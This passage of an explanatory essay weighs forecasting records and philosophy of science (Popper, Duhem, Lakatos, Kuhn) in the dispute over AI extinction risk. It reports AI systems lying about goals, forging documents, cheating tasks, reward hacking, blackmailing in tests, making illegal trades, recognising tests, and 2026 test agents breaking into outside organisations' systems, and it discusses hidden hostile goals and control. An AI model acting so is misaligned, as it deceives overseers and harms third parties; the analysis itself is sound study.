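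Even if that reply succeeds, the guarantee is about average loss, with every round counted equally. After 10,000 rounds, the weighted average's total loss may exceed the best predictor's by about 107, and missing a catastrophe would add at most 1. So someone could follow the method perfectly, ignore the one predictor who predicted the catastrophe, and still stay within the bound. Solomonoff's convergence theorem has the same weakness. Track records are a much better guide to questions that come up often, where later successes can make up for an early mistake.

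### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

People who make forecasts about AI now have track records that we can check. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and the answers to 38 are now known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on those 38, four of which were about AI benchmarks. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

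| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But the same general progress in AI probably produced all four. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* similarly reports that some forecasting experts regard the underestimates since 2022 as one large correlated failure. On that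 view, the likelihood ratio may be closer to 3.

The two groups' median forecasts for extinction are 0.38% and 3%, which average 1.7% with equal weights. A weight ratio of 3 in favor of the second group raises the average to 2.3%, and a ratio of 65 raises it to 3.0%. So even if skill at predicting benchmarks carried over completely to predicting extinction, the estimate would not quite double.

Across all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The experts did worse on some questions about climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Whether the experts deserve more weight therefore depends on which questions we count, so relying on track records brings back the reference class problem.

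Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A no-change algorithm would also have an excellent record on human extinction until humanity died out.

Later forecasts have a mixed record. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes one exception among the benchmarks. The median forecast for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, was 20 percentage points too low. Many respondents had expected AI companies to avoid reporting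 high scores on it because such scores would attract scrutiny. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Pessimists can reasonably take this as a reason to distrust forecasters who expect AI to develop slowly. But a forecaster can be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about how it will affect people.

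### Does this skill carry over to catastrophe?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence about future milestones, but deny that it is evidence about extinction, for which they see no reference class. If accurate forecasters tended to share a view of existential risk, that would be some reason to adopt it. The tournament offers a partial test of whether they do, and the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, none of them statistically significant. So even someone who thinks the skill carries over cannot use these records to choose between the two sides.

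Skill at forecasting one kind of question doesn't always extend to another, as AI forecasters show. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. But Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. An example of a conditional question is how likely a stock market crash is if one party wins an election. Many questions about AI policy are also conditional. Long-term questions are even harder to test, because researchers would have to wait decades for the answers.

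Researchers have tried to avoid waiting for outcomes by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In studies of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which they doubt for AI extinction. They also point out that forecasters can now predict numbers close to the published medians. If everyone did that, they would all score well without anyone learning anything about AI.

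### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster with a good record could still habitually exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and a large number of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%. They calculate that a 95% chance of F outscoring G would require on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

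Their calculation leaves out constant factors and supposes that F and G forecast different events. Let d be F's average advantage per forecast and V the variance of the difference between their scores. If the total difference roughly follows a bell curve, the required number of forecasts is

N ≈ 2.7 × V / d²

With the logarithmic score, d is about 0.000025. If F and G forecast different events, V is 0.5 and N is about two billion. If they forecast the same events, V falls to about 0.000025 and N to about 108,000. The table gives the results for both scores.

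| Score | Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | Different events, with constants | Same events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 million | 2 billion | 108,000 |
| Brier | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 80,000 |

F's advantage is the same in both cases, but the amount of luck is not. When the two forecast different events, G may simply get an easier set, and it takes an enormous number of forecasts for that luck to even out. When they forecast the same events, they give identical answers to 99% of the questions, so their scores on those questions cancel. Only the other 1% contribute anything to the difference. (About five of those rare events would actually happen in 108,000 forecasts, so the bell curve is a crude approximation and the true number is somewhat higher.)

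An evaluator who asked only about events that F puts below 1% would need only about a thousand forecasts. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a probability of 1%, and another gives each of them one in a million. If none of the events happens, the likelihood ratio is about 20 to 1 against the first forecaster. An evaluator can therefore detect exaggeration of rare risks, although an overall score based mostly on ordinary questions can easily hide it.

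Overall scores can fail to detect even ordinary differences in skill. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time by chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules encourage high estimates of rare risks. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens incurs an infinite penalty. They argue that a forecaster who is unsure of a small probability should therefore choose the higher end of her range. But this doesn't follow, because her expected score is best when she reports the probability she actually believes. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million,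 the axioms of probability require her to answer about 0.5%, the average of the two.

The main obstacle for AI risk is finding comparable events, since there is no set of 300 independent cases in which AI could have destroyed humanity. An evaluator could use pandemics, wars and industrial accidents instead, but a forecaster might be accurate about all of these and still overestimate or underestimate the danger from AI. Waiting would hardly help either. Human survival until 2100 would favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03, and if AI causes extinction before then, nobody will be able to use the evidence.

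## The dispute over whether today's AI behaviour is evidence about later systems

Waiting to see whether AI destroys humanity would be useless, but people can observe how present systems behave. Most are polite and helpful most of the time. Optimists take this as evidence that developers know how to make AI safe, while pessimists think it is a poor guide to what a far more capable system would do.

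Yudkowsky and Soares defend the pessimistic view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). As *IABIED Book Review* explains, they argue that if anybody builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

### Cookies at the office

On the book's website, in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast an AI that deeply wants to be helpful with one whose stranger drives happen to coincide with helpfulness under typical conditions. They think only unusual cases can tell the two apart, because both would help an ordinary user. Their examples include an early version of Claude Opus 4 that lied about its goals and forged legal documents, another Claude model that cheated on programming tasks, and ChatGPT encouraging users' delusions even though it says, when asked, that doing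 so is harmful. They call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers have repeatedly trained them to seem friendly. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the site, they add that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice.

The founders of the AI company Mechanize replied two months later in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They think a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should make predictions about the systems people are training now, though they don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

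Barnett and colleagues compare the pessimists' reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to work plans to poison the office. Even if most of the possible goals that would lead someone to share cookies are not generous, they find the poisoning hypothesis implausible without specific evidence that he wants to kill people. They think the same about the hypothesis that friendly AI systems have hidden hostile goals.

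The cookie example is a good one, but it supports less than they want. A poisoner would bring cookies too, so the cookies hardly favour either hypothesis. People eat them because they know from experience that colleagues hardly ever poison anyone. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could have killed everyone and chose not to. The example also involves deliberate deceit, which Yudkowsky and Soares's theory doesn't require. A closer parallel would be a colleague who bakes because he loves being thanked. He is hiding nothing and his cookies are safe, but they don't show what he would do if he had the power to make people thank him.

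Defenders of the theory have other replies. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, suggests that developers may train later models less for helpfulness and more for success, so those models might not be as friendly as today's. S.K. also points out that no present AI could survive without people and so would gain nothing by killing them, which means we should expect to see no plots whether or not the theory is true. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that many arguments for AI risk are necessarily logical rather than empirical, since the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. This explains why direct evidence might be missing, but logic alone can't establish what goals a trained system will have, because at least one premise has to come from experience, as Hume argued about bread.

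### Likelihood ratios of 1 and 3

Suppose a new AI system behaves well for a year, and we want to know whether its goals are dangerous, meaning that they would lead it to kill or overpower people once it could. If weak systems with dangerous goals behave exactly like safe ones, the year of good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way. If such a year is three times as probable for a safe system as for a dangerous one, it cuts the odds of dangerous goals to a third of their previous value.

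| Prior probability of dangerous goals | After a friendly year, ratio of 1 | After a friendly year, ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 3.6% |

A ratio of 3 could arise if safe systems always have friendly years, while two-thirds of dangerous systems show that they are dangerous within a year and the other third never do while they are weak. A friendly year then has a probability of 1 for a safe system and 1/3 for a dangerous one. A second friendly year would add no evidence, because any dangerous system that got through the first belongs to the third that never show it while weak. Millions of friendly conversations are therefore weaker evidence than they sound. They would be overwhelming evidence if each one were an independent chance for dangerous goals to show. But if a system's goals conflict with ours only when it is powerful, all the conversations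 it has while weak will be friendly for the same reason.

The same arithmetic applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who hold that the misbehaviour on their list looks "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". If misbehaviour supports the theory, a clean record would have counted against it. Suppose a pessimist had thought such misbehaviour 90% likely if the theory is true and 30% likely if it is false. Seeing it triples her odds on the theory, but a clean record would have cut them to a seventh of what they were. If she had instead chosen probabilities of 6% and 2%, seeing misbehaviour would still triple her odds, and a clean record would lower them by only about 4%. But then she couldn't say that her theory had led her to expect the misbehaviour.

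Barnett and colleagues deny that the misbehaviour supports the theory, because they consider everything on the list distinctly human and rare. S.K., a reader of their essay, replies that some models' fascination with spirals is not human. Another reader thought the question hardly mattered, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. That seems right, because evidence that AI systems have human faults makes alien drives less likely but doesn't show that the systems are safe.

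When the ratio is close to 1, the dispute depends on the prior. Yudkowsky and Soares support theirs partly with a version of the counting argument and partly with an analogy to evolution: natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, yet humans invented birth control. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns during her life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network. They prefer to compare training with upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will most likely condemn it too. One reader replied that developers can adjust every parameter, but only by using a simple measure of success that they choose largely by trial and error. Both sides extrapolate from one kind of learning to another, and neither has shown that its analogy is close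 enough to justify a prior near 0% or 100%.

### Russell's chicken

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. On the morning it died, the chicken had more evidence than ever that its owner would feed it.

Observing more meals would not have helped the chicken, because the farmer would have fed it every day whether he was keeping it as a pet or fattening it for dinner. The likelihood ratio of each meal was therefore 1. Better evidence would have been what happened to other chickens at that age, or whether the farmer still fed an old hen that had stopped laying. A good record misleads when either of two causes would have produced it and those causes are about to have different effects. This resembles Goodman's riddle, except that nobody has any reason to think that emeralds are grue, whereas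 farmers do fatten chickens.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will go through a change like this. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they argue that developers must make an AI safe before it is able to kill everyone, and that their methods must then keep working afterwards, in conditions they could never test. They imagine finding out whether a co-worker called Bob would be a good dictator of a country by making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still stop him, so his good conduct shows little about how he would use an army. (AI models can sometimes recognise tests, so this problem already affects some evaluations.)

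In the online discussion *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, an alignment researcher replied that there will be many Bobs. The first will do an intern's work, and later ones may manage teams or run a town. He thought it very unlikely that they would all hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Other participants answered that only an AI that can win has a good reason to try, so the last step remains untested, however gradual the earlier ones are.

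Another participant remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Every inference from tested cases to untested ones crosses some gap, so anyone who objects to a gap has to explain why it matters. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this one matters because gaining the power to win changes what it is worthwhile for an AI to do. Their explanation is strong if AI systems have long-term goals and wait for the right moment to act. If their goals are short-term, or they are too clumsy to wait, dangerous systems will probably reveal themselves early and the many Bobs will be informative.

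In *'Interpretability' and 'alignment' are fool's errands*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2024) argues that no amount of evidence could show that a language model will always behave well. He says the model may have learned any of infinitely many functions. For every function that would make it always behave well, infinitely many others fit everything observed so far but produce harmful behaviour under some condition that has not yet come up. He argues that examining the model's internal workings doesn't help, because researchers have to interpret those from observations too. He concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment.

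Arvan is right that good behaviour never entails good goals, but this leaves open whether behaviour can make some goals much more probable than others. The fact that past loaves were nourishing doesn't entail that the next one will be either, yet nobody concludes that it is probably poisonous. Arvan's conclusion about probability needs the further assumption that the harmful functions have most of the prior probability, and, as with the counting argument, their number doesn't establish this. Someone could give 99% to a single good function and divide the remaining 1% among infinitely many harmful ones, with half a percent for the first, a quarter of a percent for the second, and so on.

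He proposes controlling AI the way societies control people, with incentives and enforcement. This is a sensible precaution, but it also relies on induction, since anyone who expects deterrence to work on AI is extrapolating from how it has worked on humans.

### Popper on what a theory rules out

The charge of unfalsifiability goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed in 1934 that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Popper accepted Hume's argument and thought science could do without induction, because scientists can try to refute theories rather than confirm them.

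By this standard the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is falsifiable. It would be false if somebody built a superintelligent AI with current techniques and everyone survived, but that experiment might kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues' real objection is that the theory rules out nothing people could observe before then. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, an optimist's reply to their essay, agrees that arguments for a high risk are unfalsifiable but adds that this doesn't make them wrong. Popper would have agreed, since he meant falsifiability to separate science from other beliefs, some of which may be true.

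Barnett and colleagues' own view has the same problem. They expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing the faults that appear. They argue that for a long period AI systems will be able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, as Microsoft can now, and that people will find and fix problems during this period. But any fault short of a catastrophe can count as one more problem to fix. If only a catastrophe could refute the claim that fixing problems will be enough, that claim is as hard to test beforehand as the claim that everyone will die.

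Both sides could improve on this by saying what they do not expect to see. The alignment researcher in the online discussion asked what evidence from current AI would change the pessimists' expectations. One participant said that near-zero failure rates on safety tasks within a model's abilities would change their expectations substantially, though probably not their overall view. The researcher himself expected that if alignment fails, people will see increasingly large failures well before any that could kill everyone, though he allowed that people might explain those failures away.

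Popper called a theory that had passed many tests "corroborated", but insisted that corroboration only describes how the theory has performed so far. Wesley Salmon objected that this leaves no reason to rely on corroborated theories when making decisions. If an official approves a new AI system because the theory that it is safe has survived testing, the official expects the theory to keep succeeding. That expectation is inductive, and corroboration in Popper's sense does not support it.

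### Duhem on which assumption to blame

Falsification is also less decisive than it looks in the swan example. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that scientists can never test a hypothesis by itself, only a group of hypotheses together. For example, astronomers in the nineteenth century found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory implied. But they had calculated its path from both Newton's theory and a list of the known planets, so they could conclude only that something in the group was false. They suspected that the list was missing a planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

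Barnett and colleagues claim that if Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is true, people should have caught AI systems plotting by now. This follows only if weak systems with alien drives would act on those drives where people could see. A defender can therefore keep the theory by giving up that assumption. To see when this is reasonable, suppose that the lack of visible plots rules out only the case where the theory and the assumption are both true, and is equally probable in the other three cases, where at least one of them is false.

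| | Theory before | Theory after | Assumption before | Assumption after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 90% | 78% | 60% | 13% |
| Critic | 50% | 9% | 90% | 82% |

These figures also assume that each person initially treats the theory and the assumption as independent. The defender blames the assumption and the critic blames the theory, but both have conditionalised correctly on the same failed prediction. The defender's response may therefore be a legitimate update from a different prior, even though it looks to the critic like an excuse. But this update commits her to thinking that alien drives mostly stay hidden in weak systems, and she can't count on seeing much of them later.

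Optimists can also blame a background assumption when evidence seems to count against their view. In one experiment a model made illegal trades, and *Alignment will happen by default* attributes this to unclear instructions, since the model had no good reason to think the people involved objected to insider trading. It supports this with another result from the same study, in which the rate of misbehaviour fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. Blaming an assumption is much more convincing when there is separate evidence against it, as there was when astronomers attributed irregularities in Uranus's orbit to an unknown planet and then observed Neptune.

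### Lakatos on progress, and whether fixes carry over

Imre Lakatos made this difference the basis of a theory of science around 1970. He thought scientists work within research programmes, each with a "hard core" of claims they refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of assumptions they adjust when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, as with Neptune. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away what has already happened. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

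Barnett and colleagues in effect accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of running a degenerating programme. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate language models, or how easily developers could make such capable systems friendly, and then claimed that their theory had always been compatible with both. Defenders can answer that AI systems do cheat and deceive, as the theory suggests they would. But a reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, was familiar long before Yudkowsky wrote about AI risk. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Predicting that reward hacking would continue was therefore not very bold, although it could have disappeared as systems became more capable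 and has not done so.

The view that iterative fixing will suffice has a better record so far. Barnett and colleagues note that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company found and patched problems, without any grand solution to alignment. But for this to count as progress in Lakatos's sense, the fixes should also work on problems they weren't designed to solve.

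Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* has evidence on both sides of that question. Training a model on prompts very similar to a blackmail test made it blackmail less in that test, but did not improve its results on a separate assessment kept out of training. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably, did improve the model's behaviour, even though this material looked nothing like any of the tests. Barnett and colleagues need this kind of success, but it comes from models that had no real prospect of overpowering anyone, so it can't show that the improvement would persist in models that did.

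Fixing a model's failures can also make its later test results weaker evidence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes their tests, passing no longer shows that it is aligned. Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time. A pass on the first attempt has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety. If the developers retrain every model that fails until it passes, both kinds will eventually pass and the ratio falls to 1, unless the retraining also makes dangerous models safe. The developers were trying to find out whether it does. They can recover some of the evidence by keeping a few tests out of the process, as Anthropic did.

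*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* compares possible levels of difficulty to building a steam engine and flying to the Moon. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, alignment is like the steam engine and they should manage it. But we would see early success with such faults even if alignment were as hard as flying to the Moon, so that success does little to rule out the harder case.

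### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. Both sides of the dispute had published their views beforehand, so the incidents are a fairer test of those views than behaviour they had already seen and explained.

Neither side had predicted incidents this specific. Yudkowsky and Soares had said that unintended drives would appear in strange, high-pressure situations, and these incidents fit that description. Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible future risks were those with direct precedents, such as flattery and reward hacking. The alignment researcher had expected failures to become visible and grow larger long before they could be fatal.

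METR investigated OpenAI's most serious incident and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to have been trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. That is close to reward hacking, which Barnett and colleagues had listed. It also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, since nobody had intended the agents to care about the scorer at a stranger's expense. But an attempt to escape human control would have been much stronger evidence for their theory.

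The motive for a break-in can greatly affect how strong the evidence is. To use invented numbers, suppose a break-in this year had a probability of 20% on Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and 10% on Barnett and colleagues' view. The break-in alone then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares. Suppose also that, given a break-in, the probability that the motive was an interest in the scorer was 50% on the first view and 90% on the second. The probability of a break-in with that motive is then 10% on the first view and 9% on the second, so the ratio falls to about 1.1. The break-in alone should therefore make someone noticeably more pessimistic, but only slightly so if they also know the motive.

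The agents' motive is uncertain. METR had to infer it from what the agents did and wrote, and a pessimist may doubt that an AI's written reasoning reveals its drives. Duhem's point also applies, because the behaviour could be due to the agents' goals, the way the companies ran the tests, or both. The OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test, so hacking was already part of their task, and Anthropic found that its own tests had been set up wrongly.

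Even on the milder reading, the incidents should worry Barnett and colleagues, who regard reward hacking as a real problem but a very long way from human extinction. An agent that attacks strangers to learn how it will be scored could do great harm without hating anyone, and a more capable one could do more. However, people discovered the failures while they could still respond, as those who believe in fixing problems iteratively expected. The next few generations of models will provide better evidence. It will support Barnett and colleagues if fixes for these break-ins also prevent new kinds of break-in, and Yudkowsky and Soares if larger break-ins keep happening despite the fixes.

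If one side predicts the next several incidents better than the other, Lakatos would call its programme progressive, but he realised that this doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to expect further success. He urged Popper to accept a "whiff of inductivism", a principle connecting success in science with truth. He offered it as a conjecture because he thought nobody could prove it. To apply that principle to superintelligent AI, we would have to assume that the theory that best predicts systems we can stop will also be the best guide to systems we can't.

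## Choosing between the "normal technology" and superintelligence frameworks

Lakatos's test is hard to apply when rival theories make the same predictions about the systems we can observe. Two accounts of AI's future published in April 2025 roughly fit this description. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, describes AI companies automating their own research and creating superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and expect it to change society over decades.

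The "normal technology" and superintelligence frameworks are each a set of assumptions, concepts and standards of evidence that people use to judge particular claims. They lead to different predictions and different views about which facts are worth measuring.

### Diffusion or research speed

Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on diffusion, the spread of a technology into people's lives and work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan divides this process into four stages: researchers develop a capability such as language models, companies turn it into products such as AI code editors, early users try these products, and people and organisations change how they work.

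Many of the barriers at the later stages lie outside the AI system, so a more capable model can't remove them by improving its own design. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it. They therefore advise readers not to change their minds about the framework because of news about capabilities, whether that is the disappointing release of GPT-5 or a breakthrough tomorrow.

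ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months, which people often cite as proof that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these were curious people trying a free product, and that the next 100 million took about a year. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are good evidence that access is different from use, but they date from 2025 or earlier and don't show how fast AI has spread since.

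*AI 2027* focuses on how much AI speeds up AI research. If better systems do more of the research that produces their successors, each generation can speed up development of the next, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI can do all of that research. Diffusion matters much less on this view, because the important changes could happen inside a few companies before most of the economy has adapted to earlier models.

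| | *AI as Normal Technology* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Central quantity | How much people use AI, and for what | How much AI speeds up AI research |
| Relevant history | Electricity, the internet and the Industrial Revolution | Recent growth in what AI systems can do |
| What limits progress | Habits, institutions, laws and a lack of real-world data | How much of the research AI can do |
| What would count most against it | AI that matches top humans at nearly everything, in use by about 2035 | Full automation of AI research without a rapid acceleration |

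Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted the last entry in their column. The last entry in the *AI 2027* column follows from that paper's argument, since the feedback loop makes its forecast so different from theirs.

### What the two sides agree on

The two groups set out where they agree in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, more cheaply and quickly. Both groups think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that AI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

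Both groups thought a single AI system might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. But neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Both thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though Kokotajlo and his colleagues only barely agreed. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

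Both frameworks give about the same probability to AI passing every benchmark while still failing at practical tasks such as booking a flight. Someone who starts with 80% confidence in one framework should therefore still have about 80% confidence after seeing this happen. This overlap makes cooperation easier, but it also means that the next few years are unlikely to settle which framework is right.

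Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kokotajlo and his colleagues about what those benchmark results would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks are poor measures of real work, and expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues agree that there is a gap between benchmark performance and real work but think it is smaller, and they regard some tests of research engineering as important evidence about when AI will automate AI research. They would still need evidence beyond the test results to show that AI which passes these tests can do the research.

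### The record by late 2026

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors had median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint statement, they had moved these to 2030, 2033 and 2035. The scenario was faster than their median forecasts even at publication, so the failure of strong AGI to arrive in 2027 would be only weak evidence against their framework.

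Their central quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research, has grown roughly as they imagined. In the scenario, the leading company's algorithms improve 50% faster in early 2026 than they would without AI assistants. METR's estimates imply that researchers' use of AI alone recently made progress on Anthropic's capability index about 1.7 times as fast. The two figures measure different things, and METR's is very uncertain. It also hardly favours either framework, because both groups said in their joint statement that they expected partial automation to accelerate research, though not dramatically. But it fits a little awkwardly with Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. They had conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if researchers achieve it.

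Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on the gap between AI's performance on tests and at work looks better. Naam's comparison suggested that AI's results on METR's tasks greatly overstate what it can do in research at OpenAI and Google. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events. In the 2026 contests, the best AI forecasters did about as well as professionals, so the prediction has held so far.

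The past year's evidence has been less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about safety. They argued that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Alexander disputed this, and their claim that advanced AI would spread slowly, in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The agents that broke into outside computer systems in 2026 are evidence that control is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor thought, although people did regain it. *AI is not normal technology* makes some of the same objections as Alexander with a further year of evidence, and suggests that the normal-technology essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its appeal to some readers, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

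### Kuhn's paradigms and values

So far each framework has done fairly well on its own central quantity. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn thought scientists often face choices like this. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists in a mature field normally work within a paradigm, meaning the shared examples, theories and standards that guide their community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* emphasises a narrower sense, in which a paradigm is a solved problem that scientists use as a model for solving others. Kuhn's examples include Ptolemy's calculations of planetary positions and Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry.

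In normal times, scientists use their paradigm to solve puzzles and don't try to refute it. They ignore conflicting results or explain them away if they can. When enough serious failures accumulate, a crisis begins, and it ends in a revolution if a rival paradigm replaces the old one. Kuhn called rival paradigms incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. Even the same word can mean different things in each. Ptolemy's followers called the sun a planet but not the earth, while Copernicus's followers called the earth a planet but not the sun.

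Kuhn had also written that nobody can settle such a choice by proof, and that a scientist who resists a new theory for life need not violate any scientific standard. His critics concluded that he had made science "a matter of mob psychology". Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, called this a total misunderstanding. He listed five values that give scientists good reasons for choosing a theory:

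- Accuracy: its consequences agree with experiments and observations.
- Consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories.
- Scope: it explains more than the facts it was designed for.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new discoveries.

Scientists who share all five values can still disagree, because the values are imprecise and can conflict. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the rest of accepted science, since the accepted explanations of falling stones and water pumps required the earth to stand still. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Predicting a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but explaining the general pattern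 of its motion took two circles per planet in Ptolemy's system and one in Copernicus's.

Each AI framework likewise does better on some of these values than the other. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about AI through 2026 "eerily accurate" but think it got the social effects wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded. A person who judges accuracy by technical progress will therefore be more impressed by his approach than one who judges it by effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework is more consistent with the history of other technologies. *AI 2027* has more scope, because Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world beyond the period they think anyone can foresee. *AI 2027* may also be simpler, since it gets most of its story from one feedback loop. The claim that AI will spread as other technologies did is also simple, but it becomes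 less so once the barriers to that spread are listed.

Kuhn thought this kind of disagreement was useful. If all scientists followed the same rule for choosing theories, they would all abandon the old theory at once, perhaps too early, or none of them would develop a new theory while it still had many faults. This is a good argument for letting researchers work within both AI frameworks. It is less helpful to a government, which has to adopt one policy for everybody.

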